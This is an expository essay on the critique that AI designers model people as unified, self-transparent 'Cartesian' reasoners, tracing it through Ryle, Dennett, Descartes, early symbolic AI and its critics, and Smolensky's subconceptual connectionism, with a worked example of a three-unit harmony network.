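# Non-conscious and subconceptual processing in the models of people used in AI design

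## The critique and its four premises

Non-conscious processing is mental processing that affects what a person thinks or does without the person being aware of it or able to report it. The subconceptual level, a term from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988), describes thinking in terms of many numerical features, each finer-grained than the everyday concepts a person could name. Some critics of artificial intelligence argue that AI designers ignore both. They say designers picture a human being as one central reasoner who knows their own beliefs and desires and acts on them, and that AI systems inherit this mistake. Several of these critics call the picture "Cartesian", after the philosopher René Descartes, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

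The critics include psychoanalysts, philosophers of technology, some alignment researchers and a physician who blogs about the deeper mind. They seldom lay out the critique step by step, but it can be reconstructed from their writings as an argument with four premises.

### Terms and an example

Value alignment means making an AI system act according to what people value. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2014 that a helpful and safe autonomous system "needs to align its values with those of the humans in its environment". Researchers have also proposed other targets for alignment, including people's instructions, intentions and preferences.

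A preference is a ranking of one option over another. People can state their preferences, or an observer can infer them from what people choose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) uses the economists' term "revealed preferences" for those inferred from behaviour.

Preference learning trains a system on people's choices, ratings or comparisons. Chatbot makers, for instance, show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, many thousands of times, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

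A reward model is a learned function that scores each output, and the score is meant to predict what people prefer. Developers fit the function to human comparisons of outputs, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, using the score in place of human judgments.

In an invented case, a woman lies in bed with her phone and watches short videos until one in the morning. The next day she says she wishes she had slept. A friend asks what kept her there, and she cannot say. The video service logged which clips she watched to the end, which she skipped, and how long she stayed. If the service ranks clips by predicted watching time, the night went well by that measure, since she could have left at any moment and kept watching. There are already several candidates for what she wanted: what she did, what she said the next day, and whatever kept her watching, which she cannot name.

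### The argument

1. Designers model people as unified reasoners with explicit, stateable wants.
2. Much of what moves people, and much of what matters to them, goes on without their awareness and below the level of concepts.
3. The designers' model enters AI systems through what the designers measure and reward.
4. A system that counts as aligned under that model therefore optimises something other than what people value.

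Alignment researchers who make the first point usually put it in terms of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the approach it criticises "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) breaks that approach into three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality consists in satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. It also criticises current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) finds that the field similarly assumes that a machine which matches people's preferences thereby matches their values.

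This charge is milder than premise 1 as it stands. A preferentist engineer needs people to have preferences that data can capture, but does not need them to be able to state those preferences, as with the video service, which never asks the woman anything.

Premise 2 combines two claims, that what moves people is non-conscious and that it is subconceptual, and either can be true without the other. The woman might have a conceptual motive she is unaware of, if she dreads tomorrow's meeting and hasn't noticed that she is putting off the morning. Or she might be aware of a pull towards one clip and away from another that is too fine-grained to name. The premise also covers both what moves people and what matters to them, but a cause of behaviour need not be a value, since a flicker of colour can hold her eye without mattering to her.

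*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the plainest academic statement of the part about awareness. It defines values as systematic preferences and argues that most of them are implicit. People do not notice that they rely on these values when they decide, so they cannot state them completely or accurately enough for anyone to program them into a computer. The other critics might not welcome the paper's conclusion that AI may well come to make better decisions than humans, but only if people give up programming values in explicitly. On that reading, premise 2 counts against writing values down as rules but leaves open whether a system could acquire them another way, such as by learning from examples.

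The third premise is about engineering practice. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), researchers in much of the safety literature treat preferences as a target, infer them from behaviour or feedback, and then optimise the system's behaviour for them, in some cases through a learned reward model. Somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of a want. If the video service logs and rewards seconds watched, then training treats more watching as what the woman wants. The engineer's own beliefs about the mind make little difference, because an engineer who has read Freud and one who has never heard of him will build the same feed if they log the same seconds and reward the same score.

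Premise 4 serves as the conclusion, though it doesn't follow from the other three by logic alone. Every measure leaves something out, so if premise 4 means only that the score and the value differ somewhere, it is true but not very interesting. It matters more if the neglected processing would have changed what the system ought to do, and if optimisation keeps pushing in the direction of the error. A feed with random errors would keep the woman up on some nights and bore her to sleep on others, which is less worrying than a feed that gets steadily better at keeping her up until one in the morning.

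*Constructive Alignment* argues that if alignment just means satisfying the preferences people express, the definition does not distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

### Who makes it, and how the versions differ

The critics criticize both the designer's model of the person the system serves and the model of the human mind that engineers draw on when they try to build a machine that thinks. The four premises concern the first, although much of the critical literature is about the second.

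Jean-Luc Mommaerts, who writes the AURELIS blog, gives the version closest to the four premises. His eSpeakers profile, *Jean-Luc Mommaerts*, lists a medical qualification, a master's degree in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, and a doctorate. In AURELIS's *Descartes’ Dual Error* (2024), he charges Descartes with two linked mistakes, denying that body and mind form a unity and denying non-conscious mental processing. An earlier post, AURELIS's *The Non-Conscious is No Automaton* (2021), describes the error differently. In that post, one way to ignore the non-conscious is to think that nothing is there, and another is to accept the word but treat the non-conscious as an automaton of levers and buttons. In the late-night example, an engineer who knows that reflex and habit keep people watching, and who tunes the feed to exploit them, still commits the error in the 2021 sense.

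All four premises appear in his posts, spread over several years. In AURELIS's *Two Takes on Human-A.I. Value Alignment* (2023), he complains that engineers talk about alignment as if human values were unproblematic, when "we don't know them" and they keep changing. In AURELIS's *The Importance of Subconceptual* (2022), he writes that "we, humans, are mainly subconceptual beings" and describes a conscious thought as the late result of neuronal interactions too fast for consciousness to follow.

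Mommaerts bases the last two premises on a contrast between "mere ego" and "total self". In AURELIS's *Which Human Values Should A.I. Align to?* (2024), the total self includes both conceptual and subconceptual thinking, while the ego is the narrower "I" that has lost touch with the rest. Either can say "I want", so asking people what they want will not show which of the two is answering. The post offers no procedure for telling them apart. In AURELIS's *Human-Centered or Ego-Centered A.I.?* (2023), he warns that well-meaning people can build ego-centred AI and call it human-centred. The closest he comes to the case of the woman with her phone is a passage on leisure in AURELIS's *Ego-Centered A.I. Downfall* (2024), where "ego demands, ego receives", and quick rewards create an appetite for more of the same and leave no time for anything deeper. That passage is about entertainment in general,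 with gaming as the example.

Mommaerts is developing his own AI coach, Lisa, which AURELIS's *Lisa* (2019) presents as a chatbot built on AURELIS principles. It is meant to supply what he finds lacking in other people's AI. Parts of the posts are the chatbot's replies. The body of *Descartes' Dual Error* deals with history, medicine and pain, and does not mention AI. Lisa applies the error to AI development in an addendum, after Mommaerts asks for an example "perhaps related to A.I." Neither his stake in the product nor the chatbot's part in the writing makes the argument wrong. But the posts are short statements of a position, and the one that gives the critique its name contains no independent evidence about how AI designers think.

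Psychoanalytic writers approach the critique through people's personal histories. Alexander Stein's *Computation is Not Mentation* (2025) argues that the effort to build intelligent machines has always gone together with an "idealized fantasy of pure cognitive decision-making". Stein holds that human thinking grows out of early relationships, life in a body, and experiences that people mostly cannot recall, all of which technologists treat as noise. His introduction to a series for the American Psychoanalytic Association, *What AI Can and Can’t Do and How Psychoanalysis Can Help*, traces the fault to engineers' sources: computer science, neuroscience, psychometrics, cognitive and behavioural psychology, and text from the internet. He proposes that the rest is left out because the affective side of personality often resists being put into words, and only what is put into words enters the statistics.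 This explanation links premise 2 to premise 3 through a more specific mechanism than any in Mommaerts's posts.

Stein's main conclusion, however, is that present systems cannot attain human-like thought and that psychoanalysts should help design them. He is a psychoanalyst himself and edits APsA's publication on AI. *Beyond the black box* (2025), a paper in a psychiatry journal, likewise argues that AI cannot capture the structures of the unconscious or replace a psychodynamic therapist. These are claims about what machines can do, and they could be true or false regardless of how well designers understand users. APsA's *Latency, Containment, and Paced Intelligence* does address alignment, but concentrates on timing. It argues that an immediate response carries outsized weight because human psychological processes need time to unfold and artificial systems have no such constraint. In the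 woman's case, a psychoanalyst who took this view would look at the missing pause between clips. Stein would ask what purpose the watching served, because he thinks a visible symptom may disguise its own cause.

The complaint that AI describes people in mechanical terms is older than either of these. In 1985 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that the habit of describing machines as people brought with it "talking about people in mechanistic terminology". The remark appears in the write-up of a lecture by the linguist Emily Bender in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR*. On the LessWrong post *The Dark Side of Cognition Hypothesis*, a commenter trained in experimental psychology makes a related objection, that research in AI and cognitive psychology relies on a "naïve Cartesian world-view" with an indivisible thinking self at its centre.

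*AI and the machinization of humans* (2026), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, takes the complaint furthest. It argues that the AI field has not created human-like intelligence and is instead redefining the human in mechanistic terms, while people and societies are actually becoming more machine-like. It discusses three examples: computation replacing thought, computation subjugating art and culture, and passive decisions driven by statistics replacing active ones. It offers an existential explanation, arguing that AI relieves people of the burden of deciding who they are, as religion once did.

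The woman tapping through clips that a ranking has chosen for her would fit the last of the three examples. The designers' model of her is mistaken, but she may also come to resemble it, which changes what premise 4 predicts. If people grow into the model, the gap between what the system optimises and what they want could shrink over the years, and a developer who tracked only that gap would record the change as progress in alignment.

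## What makes a model of the mind Cartesian

The critics' word "Cartesian" can refer to at least five theses:

- Dualism: mind and body are distinct substances, and either could exist without the other.
- Self-transparency: a mind knows its own contents.
- Intellectualism: intelligent action follows from prior explicit thought about what to do.
- The central theatre: everything comes together in one place for experience and decision.
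- Bodily mechanism: the body is a machine.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked dualism, self-transparency and intellectualism in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) as parts of what he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". According to that dogma, people know the present workings of their own minds directly and cannot be wrong about them. Ryle remarks that Freud had already given evidence against this, since people act on impulses they vigorously disavow. He says defenders of the dogma fell back on the claim that self-knowledge holds in normal circumstances.

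Ryle calls intellectualism the "intellectualist legend". On this view, every intelligent act is two acts, considering the right rule and then carrying it out, so a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle answers that a witty person makes good jokes and spots bad ones without being able to state a recipe for either. His main objection is a regress. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A man about to rescue a drowning swimmer knows thousands of rules and has to think of one about rescue. If thinking of the right rule always required an earlier act of consideration, he would need a rule for picking rules, then a rule for picking that one, and so on, and could never start the rescue. Some intelligent activity must therefore happen without prior consideration of rules. Ryle accepts that people often plan, as chess players do.

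The theatre comes from Daniel Dennett, who argued against it in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In one experiment he discusses, a red spot flashes on a screen and then a green spot flashes a little to one side. People report a single spot that moves across and turns green on the way, although they cannot have seen green before the green spot appeared. The brain might delay the whole scene until it has both flashes and then present an edited version, or it might present the flashes as they come and then rewrite the memory. Dennett argues that no fact could decide between these, because there is no moment when the contents arrive on a stage. He called belief in such a stage in the brain "Cartesian materialism", since scientists who have given up the soul can still hold it. In *Conscious vision and the perils of Cartesian materialism*, Blackmore finds the same error in colleagues who assume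 "that there is a moment at which consciousness happens".

### Holding one thesis without the rest

Frederic Myers, a Victorian psychical researcher, believed in a soul that survives the body. He also believed that most of the self lies below the threshold of awareness, and that works of genius emerge from there fully formed. He was a dualist who rejected both self-transparency and intellectualism.

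John Locke denied that anyone can think without being conscious of it, but he left open whether God might have given matter the power to think. He also did not assume that people act on their best reasoning. In his example, a drunkard sees clearly that drink is ruining him but goes to the tavern anyway, because a felt uneasiness moves the will more than a distant good does.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended intellectualism as a materialist. In a 1968 paper he imagined a little man in the head who looks up the instructions for tying shoes and calls them out to the muscles. He thought this was the right kind of explanation once machinery replaced the little man. The person need not know the instructions. Dennett's Cartesian materialists drop dualism but keep the theatre, and they need not accept self-transparency, since much can happen in the mind outside the theatre. On bodily mechanism,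 Ryle cites Thomas Hobbes as having accepted that human nature differs from clockwork only in complexity. Hobbes defined the will as the last appetite before action, which leaves no special role for a reasoning intellect.

Philosophers also distinguish between the different claims called Cartesian. Boris Hennig takes four "closely related but distinguishable" objections to Cartesianism from Sebastian Rödl, starting with one against infallible introspection, and admits that he could as well have invented an anti-Cartesian straw man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Cartesianism survived the death of substance dualism because current debates about the mind still share other Cartesian assumptions. An engineer can therefore be a materialist and still be Cartesian, and a critic who calls the engineer Cartesian has to say which thesis they object to.

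### What Descartes held

Descartes was a dualist about mind and body and a mechanist about the body. In the *Sixth Meditation* (1641) he reasons that he can clearly understand himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He concludes that mind and body are distinct, because God could create separately any two things that can be clearly understood separately. As a mechanist, he held that bodies, including the whole of every animal, work by the arrangement of their parts.

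Descartes did not extend mechanical explanation to the human mind, so a model that treats the mind as a mechanism contradicts him. In 1637 he proposed two tests for telling a machine built to look like a person from a real one. The first was language, since the machine would never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. The second was range of action. He argued that the machine would fail at some tasks because it would need a particular arrangement of parts for each kind of action, while reason can be used in every situation.

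AURELIS is at best half right that Descartes denied the unity of body and mind, the first of the two errors it finds in him. In the same *Meditation*, Descartes says that he is not in his body as a sailor is in a ship. A sailor sees damage to the hull and judges that it needs repair. If the mind were in the body in that way, a person whose body needed food would understand this without feeling hungry. But people do feel hunger, which Descartes calls a confused way of thinking that arises from the "intermingling" of mind and body.

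In May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how the soul can push anything if it only thinks and has no extension. Her letter opens Jonathan Bennett's 2017 version of the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*. Descartes replied that the union of soul and body is a basic notion, which nobody can explain in terms of thought alone or matter alone. People grasp it through the senses and in ordinary life, and lose sight of it when they philosophise. He claimed to spend only a few hours a year on thoughts that use the intellect by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* attributes the interaction problem to a misconception of his theory of the union. But Elisabeth had the theory from Descartes himself, and she still objected that the senses showed her that the soul moves the body but not how.

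AURELIS's second charge, that Descartes denied non-conscious mental processing, is closer to the truth. *Cartesian Consciousness Reconsidered* (2012) confirms that he made consciousness the mark of the mental, so that all thoughts are conscious and nothing else is. It adds that he also seems to describe many unconscious thoughts, and it resolves the conflict by arguing that his work allows for different types and degrees of consciousness. A person can also be conscious of a thought without knowing it well. In 1637 Descartes wrote that to learn people's real opinions he would pay more attention to what they did than to what they said, partly because many people do not know what they believe. An engineer who infers preferences from clicks for the same reason could cite him in support.

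Descartes's record on the other two theses is mixed. He thought that judging well was enough for acting well, which is intellectualist. But he also observed that people who fall throw out their hands to protect their heads without any help from reason. He believed that a fine matter, the "animal spirits", ran through the nerves, and he told Elisabeth in 1644 that the soul steers it only indirectly, by thinking of something else, as when shame brings on a blush. So he recognised plenty of processing that people neither notice nor direct, and assigned it to the bodily machine. That is closer to the levers and buttons of AURELIS's 2021 post. He came closest to a literal theatre when he placed the soul's main seat in the pineal gland, because he thought that the other parts of the brain come in pairs and that the soul needs a single place where the images from two eyes can become one.

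### The charge that survives

"Cartesian mechanism" combines a Hobbesian view of what a mind is made of with a simplified Cartesian view of what it does. Ryle offers one way to explain how the two fit together. In *The Concept of Mind* he argues that Descartes modelled the mind on the mechanics he was trying to protect it from, as a second set of causes and effects that was invisible and weightless. Ryle calls such minds "spectral machines". A computer scientist who builds a reasoning program can keep this model of the mind as a machine and need only drop the claim that the machine is immaterial.

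In the critique of AI, a Cartesian model of the person combines self-transparency with intellectualism, and usually assigns both the knowing and the reasoning to a single central reasoner. Applied to the woman watching videos in bed, the model implies that she knows what she wants from the next clip and taps on it for that reason. The critique does not depend on dualism or on the view of the body as a machine.

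It is hard to find anyone who would endorse this view. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett observes that Ryle left his targets "anonymous and timeless". He defends this choice because everybody scoffs at the errors once they are pointed out, yet few people avoid them. Dennett may be right, but a charge against unnamed people is difficult to check. Early AI is a better test because its founders said what they thought a mind was and wrote programs based on those ideas.

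### Early AI as a model of people

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave early AI its best-known statement of principle in a lecture published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns it can combine into larger structures, and that has processes to create, copy, change and destroy those structures. The symbols can stand for things in the world. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has everything general intelligence needs, and that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out to be one.

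Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, for example, written with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, compares the present situation with the goal, looks for a difference, and picks an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If something blocks the operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the father's next goal is to reach the shop by telephone.

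This is intellectualism, because goals and operations are written out before any action. But the symbol-system hypothesis does not require self-transparency, since a person need not be aware of the symbols. Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while they turned one logical formula into another, and compared the transcripts with the program's trace. The method assumes that people can report some of their thinking, but Newell and Simon treated the talk as behaviour to be explained and inferred what it left out.

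Expert systems, which became a business in the 1980s, relied much more on experts' self-knowledge. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote the answers down as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, had several hundred such rules about bacterial infections, and in a blind evaluation outside specialists rated its treatment advice at least as highly as that of Stanford doctors. So in a narrow field, experts' accounts of their own judgement are sometimes good enough to use. But the builders also complained of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", because the experts often could not state their rules, or stated rules that they did not follow.

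### Four objections from practice

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who knew the early AI laboratories at first hand, applied Ryle's regress argument to their work. A rule applies only to situations of a certain kind, so a program needs to tell which facts make a situation one of that kind. If it uses further rules to do this, the same problem arises for those rules. Dreyfus argued that people avoid the regress because their bodies, needs and familiarity with a situation make some things stand out as relevant before any rule is applied. He and his brother Stuart later described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. The test involved only one player and a few games, but it suggests that strong play can continue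 while deliberate reasoning is occupied with something else, which counts against the view that skill consists of deliberate reasoning.

Terry Winograd worked in AI before he became a critic of it. His program SHRDLU, finished around 1970, followed typed English instructions about toy blocks in a simulated world. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores rejected what they called the rationalistic tradition, in which people should describe a situation as objects with definite properties, find general rules about those objects, and apply the rules to decide what to do. In their example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, but the water is in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is literally true but useless to a thirsty person, though someone worried about damp might have wanted it. Winograd and Flores concluded that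 what counts as water depends on a background of purposes that nobody could write out in full, because people notice parts of it only when something goes wrong.

Cartesian assumptions are hard to avoid, even for their critics. As a remedy, Winograd and Flores designed the Coordinator, office software that had people label their messages as requests, promises and the like. Lucy Suchman objected that it imposed a fixed set of explicit categories on conversations people had managed without them.

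Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had already closely studied the problems that explicit models cause. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she filmed pairs of beginners using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each kind of copying job, and it displayed the next instruction when its sensors registered the expected action. It could detect a pressed button, but not two people pointing, reading aloud and arguing about what an instruction meant. If they did the wrong thing but set off the right sensor, the system continued with its plan, and the mistake became apparent several steps later. Suchman accepted that people make plans. Someone about to canoe through rapids may plan a route from the bank, she wrote, but in the water relies on whatever skills they have. The plan helps the canoeist get into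 a good position but does not control each stroke.

Her study is directly relevant to systems that serve people, because the copier contained a model of its user. The model represented the user as acting from an explicit plan, and the copier's help failed when the user was doing something else.

Philip Agre trained in AI at MIT and came to think that the field's programs reproduced an old division between a mind that reasons over an internal model of the world and a body that carries out its orders. In 1987 he and David Chapman presented Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. A conventional planner would have named every block and bee, recorded its position, and worked out a sequence of moves. Pengi kept track of things only by their part in the action, such as the block it was about to kick or the bee that was chasing it, and decided what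 to do from moment to moment. Agre's *Computation and Human Experience* (1997) argues that most everyday activity is routine, and that people's surroundings guide much of the behavior that the planning approach attributes to internal reasoning. Pengi does not prove this about people, because Agre and Chapman built its visual abilities by hand for one game, and arcade games reward quick reactions more than tasks such as filing a tax return do.

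### A relational criticism

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane questions an unstated assumption of the five theses, that the individual is the right unit to start from. In a 2017 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, she contrasted Descartes's solitary thinker with the saying, common in southern African philosophy, that a person is a person through other persons. She also drew on the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin, for whom people come to know themselves through dialogue with others. Her *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021) applies the argument to machine learning. If people exist in relationships and keep changing with them, then a system that sorts individuals by fixed attributes treats them as settled when they are still changing. A hiring model fitted to past promotions, for instance, uses an employer's past treatment of a group as if it were a fact about the next applicant. Birhane argues that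 the harm falls mostly on people at the margins, and that designers should start from their experience.

This criticism also applies to critics who want AI to serve a deeper self. A complete account of the non-conscious processing inside the woman's head would still leave out the friends who send her clips and the colleagues she is dreading. A defender of individual models can reply that wants with social causes are still somebody's wants, and that she is the one who will be tired in the morning. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect her wants to stay the same when her relationships change.

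### Rules that nobody notices

The symbolists replied to Dreyfus and those who followed him that symbol manipulation need not be conscious, so evidence that people act without deliberating does not count against it. Simon's best example was chess. He and William Chase reported in 1973 that a master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could reconstruct far more of it than a beginner could. The advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. They inferred that masters store many familiar patterns, which Simon estimated at tens of thousands, and that recognising a pattern brings plausible moves to mind. The player notices the move but not the recognition that prompted it. On this account, Kaplan could play well while adding numbers because recognition needed little of his attention.

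Simon made the same reply to Suchman and Agre in a 1993 paper with Alonso Vera. They counted even Pengi as a symbol system because something in it stood for the bee chasing it. That defence weakens the hypothesis considerably, because if any internal state that tracks a bee is a symbol, nearly every useful program qualifies as a symbol system.

Ryle had foreseen the appeal to rules that people follow without noticing. In *The Concept of Mind* he mentions the concession that the required thinking may be very swift and go "quite unmarked by the agent", and his regress argument applies to such thinking too. The usual answer is that a computer program may look up instructions, but the hardware at the lowest level is simply built to carry them out, so the regress ends in steps that take no intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor, who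 devoted much effort to this dispute, acknowledged that if mechanistic answers to Ryle's questions are a mistake then "I am in trouble". The philosopher Julia Tanney has argued that his responses fail. The hardware answer does seem to stop the regress, and it does so by granting Ryle's conclusion that intelligence cannot consist of consulting rules all the way down.

The reply also distinguishes explicit wants from wants that a person can state, which the critique's first premise combines. In Simon's theory, a chess master's patterns are explicit because the system stores them as symbols, but the master cannot list them. Symbolic AI as a theory of mind was therefore intellectualist but not committed to self-transparency. The full charge fits expert systems better, because their builders accepted what experts told them, and it partly fits Suchman's photocopier, whose designers assumed a user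 with a plan. Still, the hidden rules in Simon's account use patterns that a player could name if somebody pointed them out, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple units, doubted that most unconscious processing uses patterns of that size.

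## What subconceptual processing is

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned that doubt into a set of hypotheses about the mind. He specified what connectionists would have to believe if they disagreed with Newell and Simon, and he separated the conceptual from the subconceptual level. He did not claim to have shown that the hypotheses were true. He called the search for an alternative to unconscious rules a hunch, and expected a serious test of it to be at least ten years away.

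### Two processors

Textbooks, laws and office procedures put knowledge into words so that many people, including beginners, can use it. A person who follows such instructions step by step is using what Smolensky calls the conscious rule interpreter. For example, a student uses it when looking up Ohm's law and putting in the numbers. The rules belong to the conceptual level because they use the concepts people consciously use to think about the task. Ordinary computers follow instructions in the same way, only faster and more reliably, so Smolensky thought conventional programs were good models of beginners.

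He attributes most skilled behaviour to a separate intuitive processor. It handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and hunches in games and problem solving, and it gradually takes over from the rule interpreter as people improve at a task. Researchers in Newell and Simon's tradition held that the intuitive processor also runs on rules, built from much the same concepts as conscious rules but applied without awareness. Connectionists were dissatisfied with this view because programs based on it were too brittle to perform like experts, nobody seemed able to write out the rules of common sense, and the approach had yielded almost no insight into how the brain represents knowledge.

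Smolensky's alternative is a network of many simple units. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each connection between two units has a numerical weight. One unit influences another by its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, so an active unit raises the other's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Some units hold the input, some hold the output, and "hidden" units lie between them. The network's knowledge is in the weights, which a learning procedure can adjust from examples, so nobody has to write rules.

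A network could still work at the conceptual level if it had one unit for coffee and another for cup. In the networks that interest Smolensky, a concept is a pattern of activation across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. He cites a program by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that learned to form the past tense of English verbs. People would describe this task with words such as "go" and "went", but the program's units stood for features that few English speakers could name, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which describe how the mouth shapes successive sounds.

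Smolensky's central hypothesis is that the intuitive processor can be described completely, formally and precisely only at the subconceptual level, which is finer than the level of everyday concepts. People can still describe intuition in everyday concepts, but their descriptions will be incomplete or only roughly right. He compares the conceptual level to Newtonian mechanics and the subconceptual level to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are strictly false, but they work very well for large, slow objects.

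### A small network

Smolensky treats each weight as a soft constraint. A positive weight means that two units should agree, a negative weight means that they should differ, and the size of the weight sets the strength of the constraint. Each constraint is soft because other constraints can outweigh it.

Take an invented network of three units, each of which is either +1 or −1. The weight between units 1 and 2 is 2, between units 1 and 3 it is 1, and between units 2 and 3 it is −0.5. Unit 1 should therefore agree with both of the others, which should differ from each other. No state can satisfy all three constraints. To score a state, multiply each weight by the activations of the two units it connects, and add the results:

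score = 2 × (unit 1 × unit 2) + 1 × (unit 1 × unit 3) − 0.5 × (unit 2 × unit 3)

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 + 1 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 − 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 + 1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 − 1 − 0.5 | −3.5 |

Reversing every sign gives the other four states, which have the same scores. The best score is 2.5, when all the units have the same value, although this violates the weakest constraint.

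The network can find this state without comparing all eight. Suppose units 1 and 2 are at +1 and unit 3 is at −1, which scores 1.5. Unit 3 receives 1 from unit 1 and −0.5 from unit 2. The total is positive, so unit 3 switches to +1 and the score rises to 2.5. Units 1 and 2 also receive positive totals, so they stay at +1 and the network settles.

Such a score is called harmony. Smolensky gives a general formula for it in *Cognition*, an essay for a 2012 volume on Alan Turing. Without the terms for single units, the formula reduces to the one above.

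If the weight between units 2 and 3 changes from −0.5 to −1.5, the all-alike state drops to 1.5 and the state in which unit 3 differs rises to 2.5. Unit 3 now settles at −1 if the other two are at +1. This violates the constraint between units 1 and 3, even though that constraint is exactly as strong as before. The effect of a soft constraint depends on the rest of the network, whereas a hard rule such as "if it rains, the match is off" has a consequence by itself.

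If the intuitive processor of the woman with the phone works like this, the joint effect of thousands of weights could have kept her watching, though none would have done so on its own. The one or two reasons a friend would expect from her might then be an incomplete explanation. One unit might respond to a cut in the first half-second of a clip and another to a slight rise in a voice, and no unit has to represent a word she knows.

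Smolensky describes a larger network he built with Rumelhart, McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. They asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as having a window or containing a toilet, and calculated the weights from the answers. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network added a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer. It had no unit for "kitchen", but the states with the highest harmony matched the typical rooms people had described. Because the features were everyday words, the model shows how a concept can emerge from smaller parts, but it doesn't show that people lack names for those parts.

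Another of his networks answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always answered correctly, as if it were applying Ohm's law. Given contradictory information or too little time, it satisfied as many constraints as it could and still gave a sensible answer. If people are similar, an engineer who studies them only when they have clear questions and plenty of time will see something close to a rule-following reasoner. A model based on those observations would fit people less well late at night with a video already playing.

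### Between symbols and neurons

Smolensky places the subconceptual level between neurons and symbols, so its units are not neurons. Like neurons, units have states that vary continuously, and their networks store knowledge in connections that can change. But neurons have positions in space, use many types of signal, and combine their inputs in intricate ways, while units have no location and just add up their inputs.

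The features that the units stand for came from linguistics and other theories of the task, because so little was known about how the brain represents language or problem solving. The subconceptual level is therefore closer to the brain in its mechanism but closer to the conceptual level in its meanings. Neuroscientists had plenty of data in 1988, but mostly about the brain's structure. Smolensky compared them to someone trying to model the solar system with detailed data on the planets' coloured bands but without Newton's laws. By the time of the Turing essay, he could cite many studies that look for meaning in patterns across hundreds of neurons, or in scans that pool the activity of millions.

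Some critics of AI overlook this distinction. Mommaerts, for instance, claims that people are mainly subconceptual because neuronal interactions underlie conscious thought. Such interactions underlie every thought, including slow, deliberate arithmetic, so pointing to them doesn't identify anything in particular that designers leave out. They would also occur if the brain were a symbol system. Smolensky's hypothesis is more specific and could turn out to be false.

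### Five terms that are easy to confuse

A mental process is non-conscious if the person is unaware of it. For example, a man might always cross the road before he reaches a certain café because his former wife used to work there, without realizing that this is why. His motive is non-conscious, even though it involves concepts he uses every day.

"Subconceptual" describes how finely a theory divides up a process. For example, a person can recognise a friend on the phone from a single "hello". A theory that explains this with hundreds of acoustic features, most of which have no everyday name, is subconceptual.

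In 1969, Dennett distinguished personal explanations, which concern a person, from subpersonal explanations, which concern the person's parts. For example, the visual system estimates depth partly by comparing the images from the two eyes. The person doesn't compare the images, but just sees that a cup is within reach. A subpersonal explanation can still use ordinary concepts. Fodor's little man is subpersonal, but his instructions for tying shoes refer to laces and loops.

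Philosophers call an experience "nonconceptual" if it contains something the person has no concept of. A shopper comparing two paint samples may be fully conscious of the difference between two similar reds without having a concept of either shade.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot state. English speakers say "a big red balloon", not "a red big balloon", though few could state the rule. A grammarian can state it in ordinary words (size comes before colour), so tacit knowledge need not be subconceptual.

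The critique's phrase "non-conscious and subconceptual" joins two of these terms, which many theorists have treated as a natural pair. *Unconscious representations 1* (Augusto, 2013) describes a traditional model of human cognition in which higher mental processes use concepts and are therefore conscious, while unconscious processes use representations below the level of concepts. Augusto argues from experiments on awareness that this model is wrong, because people can also process conceptual representations unconsciously. If he is right, a process can be non-conscious without being subconceptual, as with the man who avoids the café.

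On Smolensky's account, conscious rule-following also has a subconceptual description, because it runs on the same network of units as intuition. Smolensky suggests that people are conscious only of patterns of activity that extend over much of the network and stay stable for a relatively long time. A beginner has to hold a rule in memory while carrying it out, and so is aware of it. With practice, the network gets from input to output without forming a lasting pattern, which would explain why awareness fades as skill grows.

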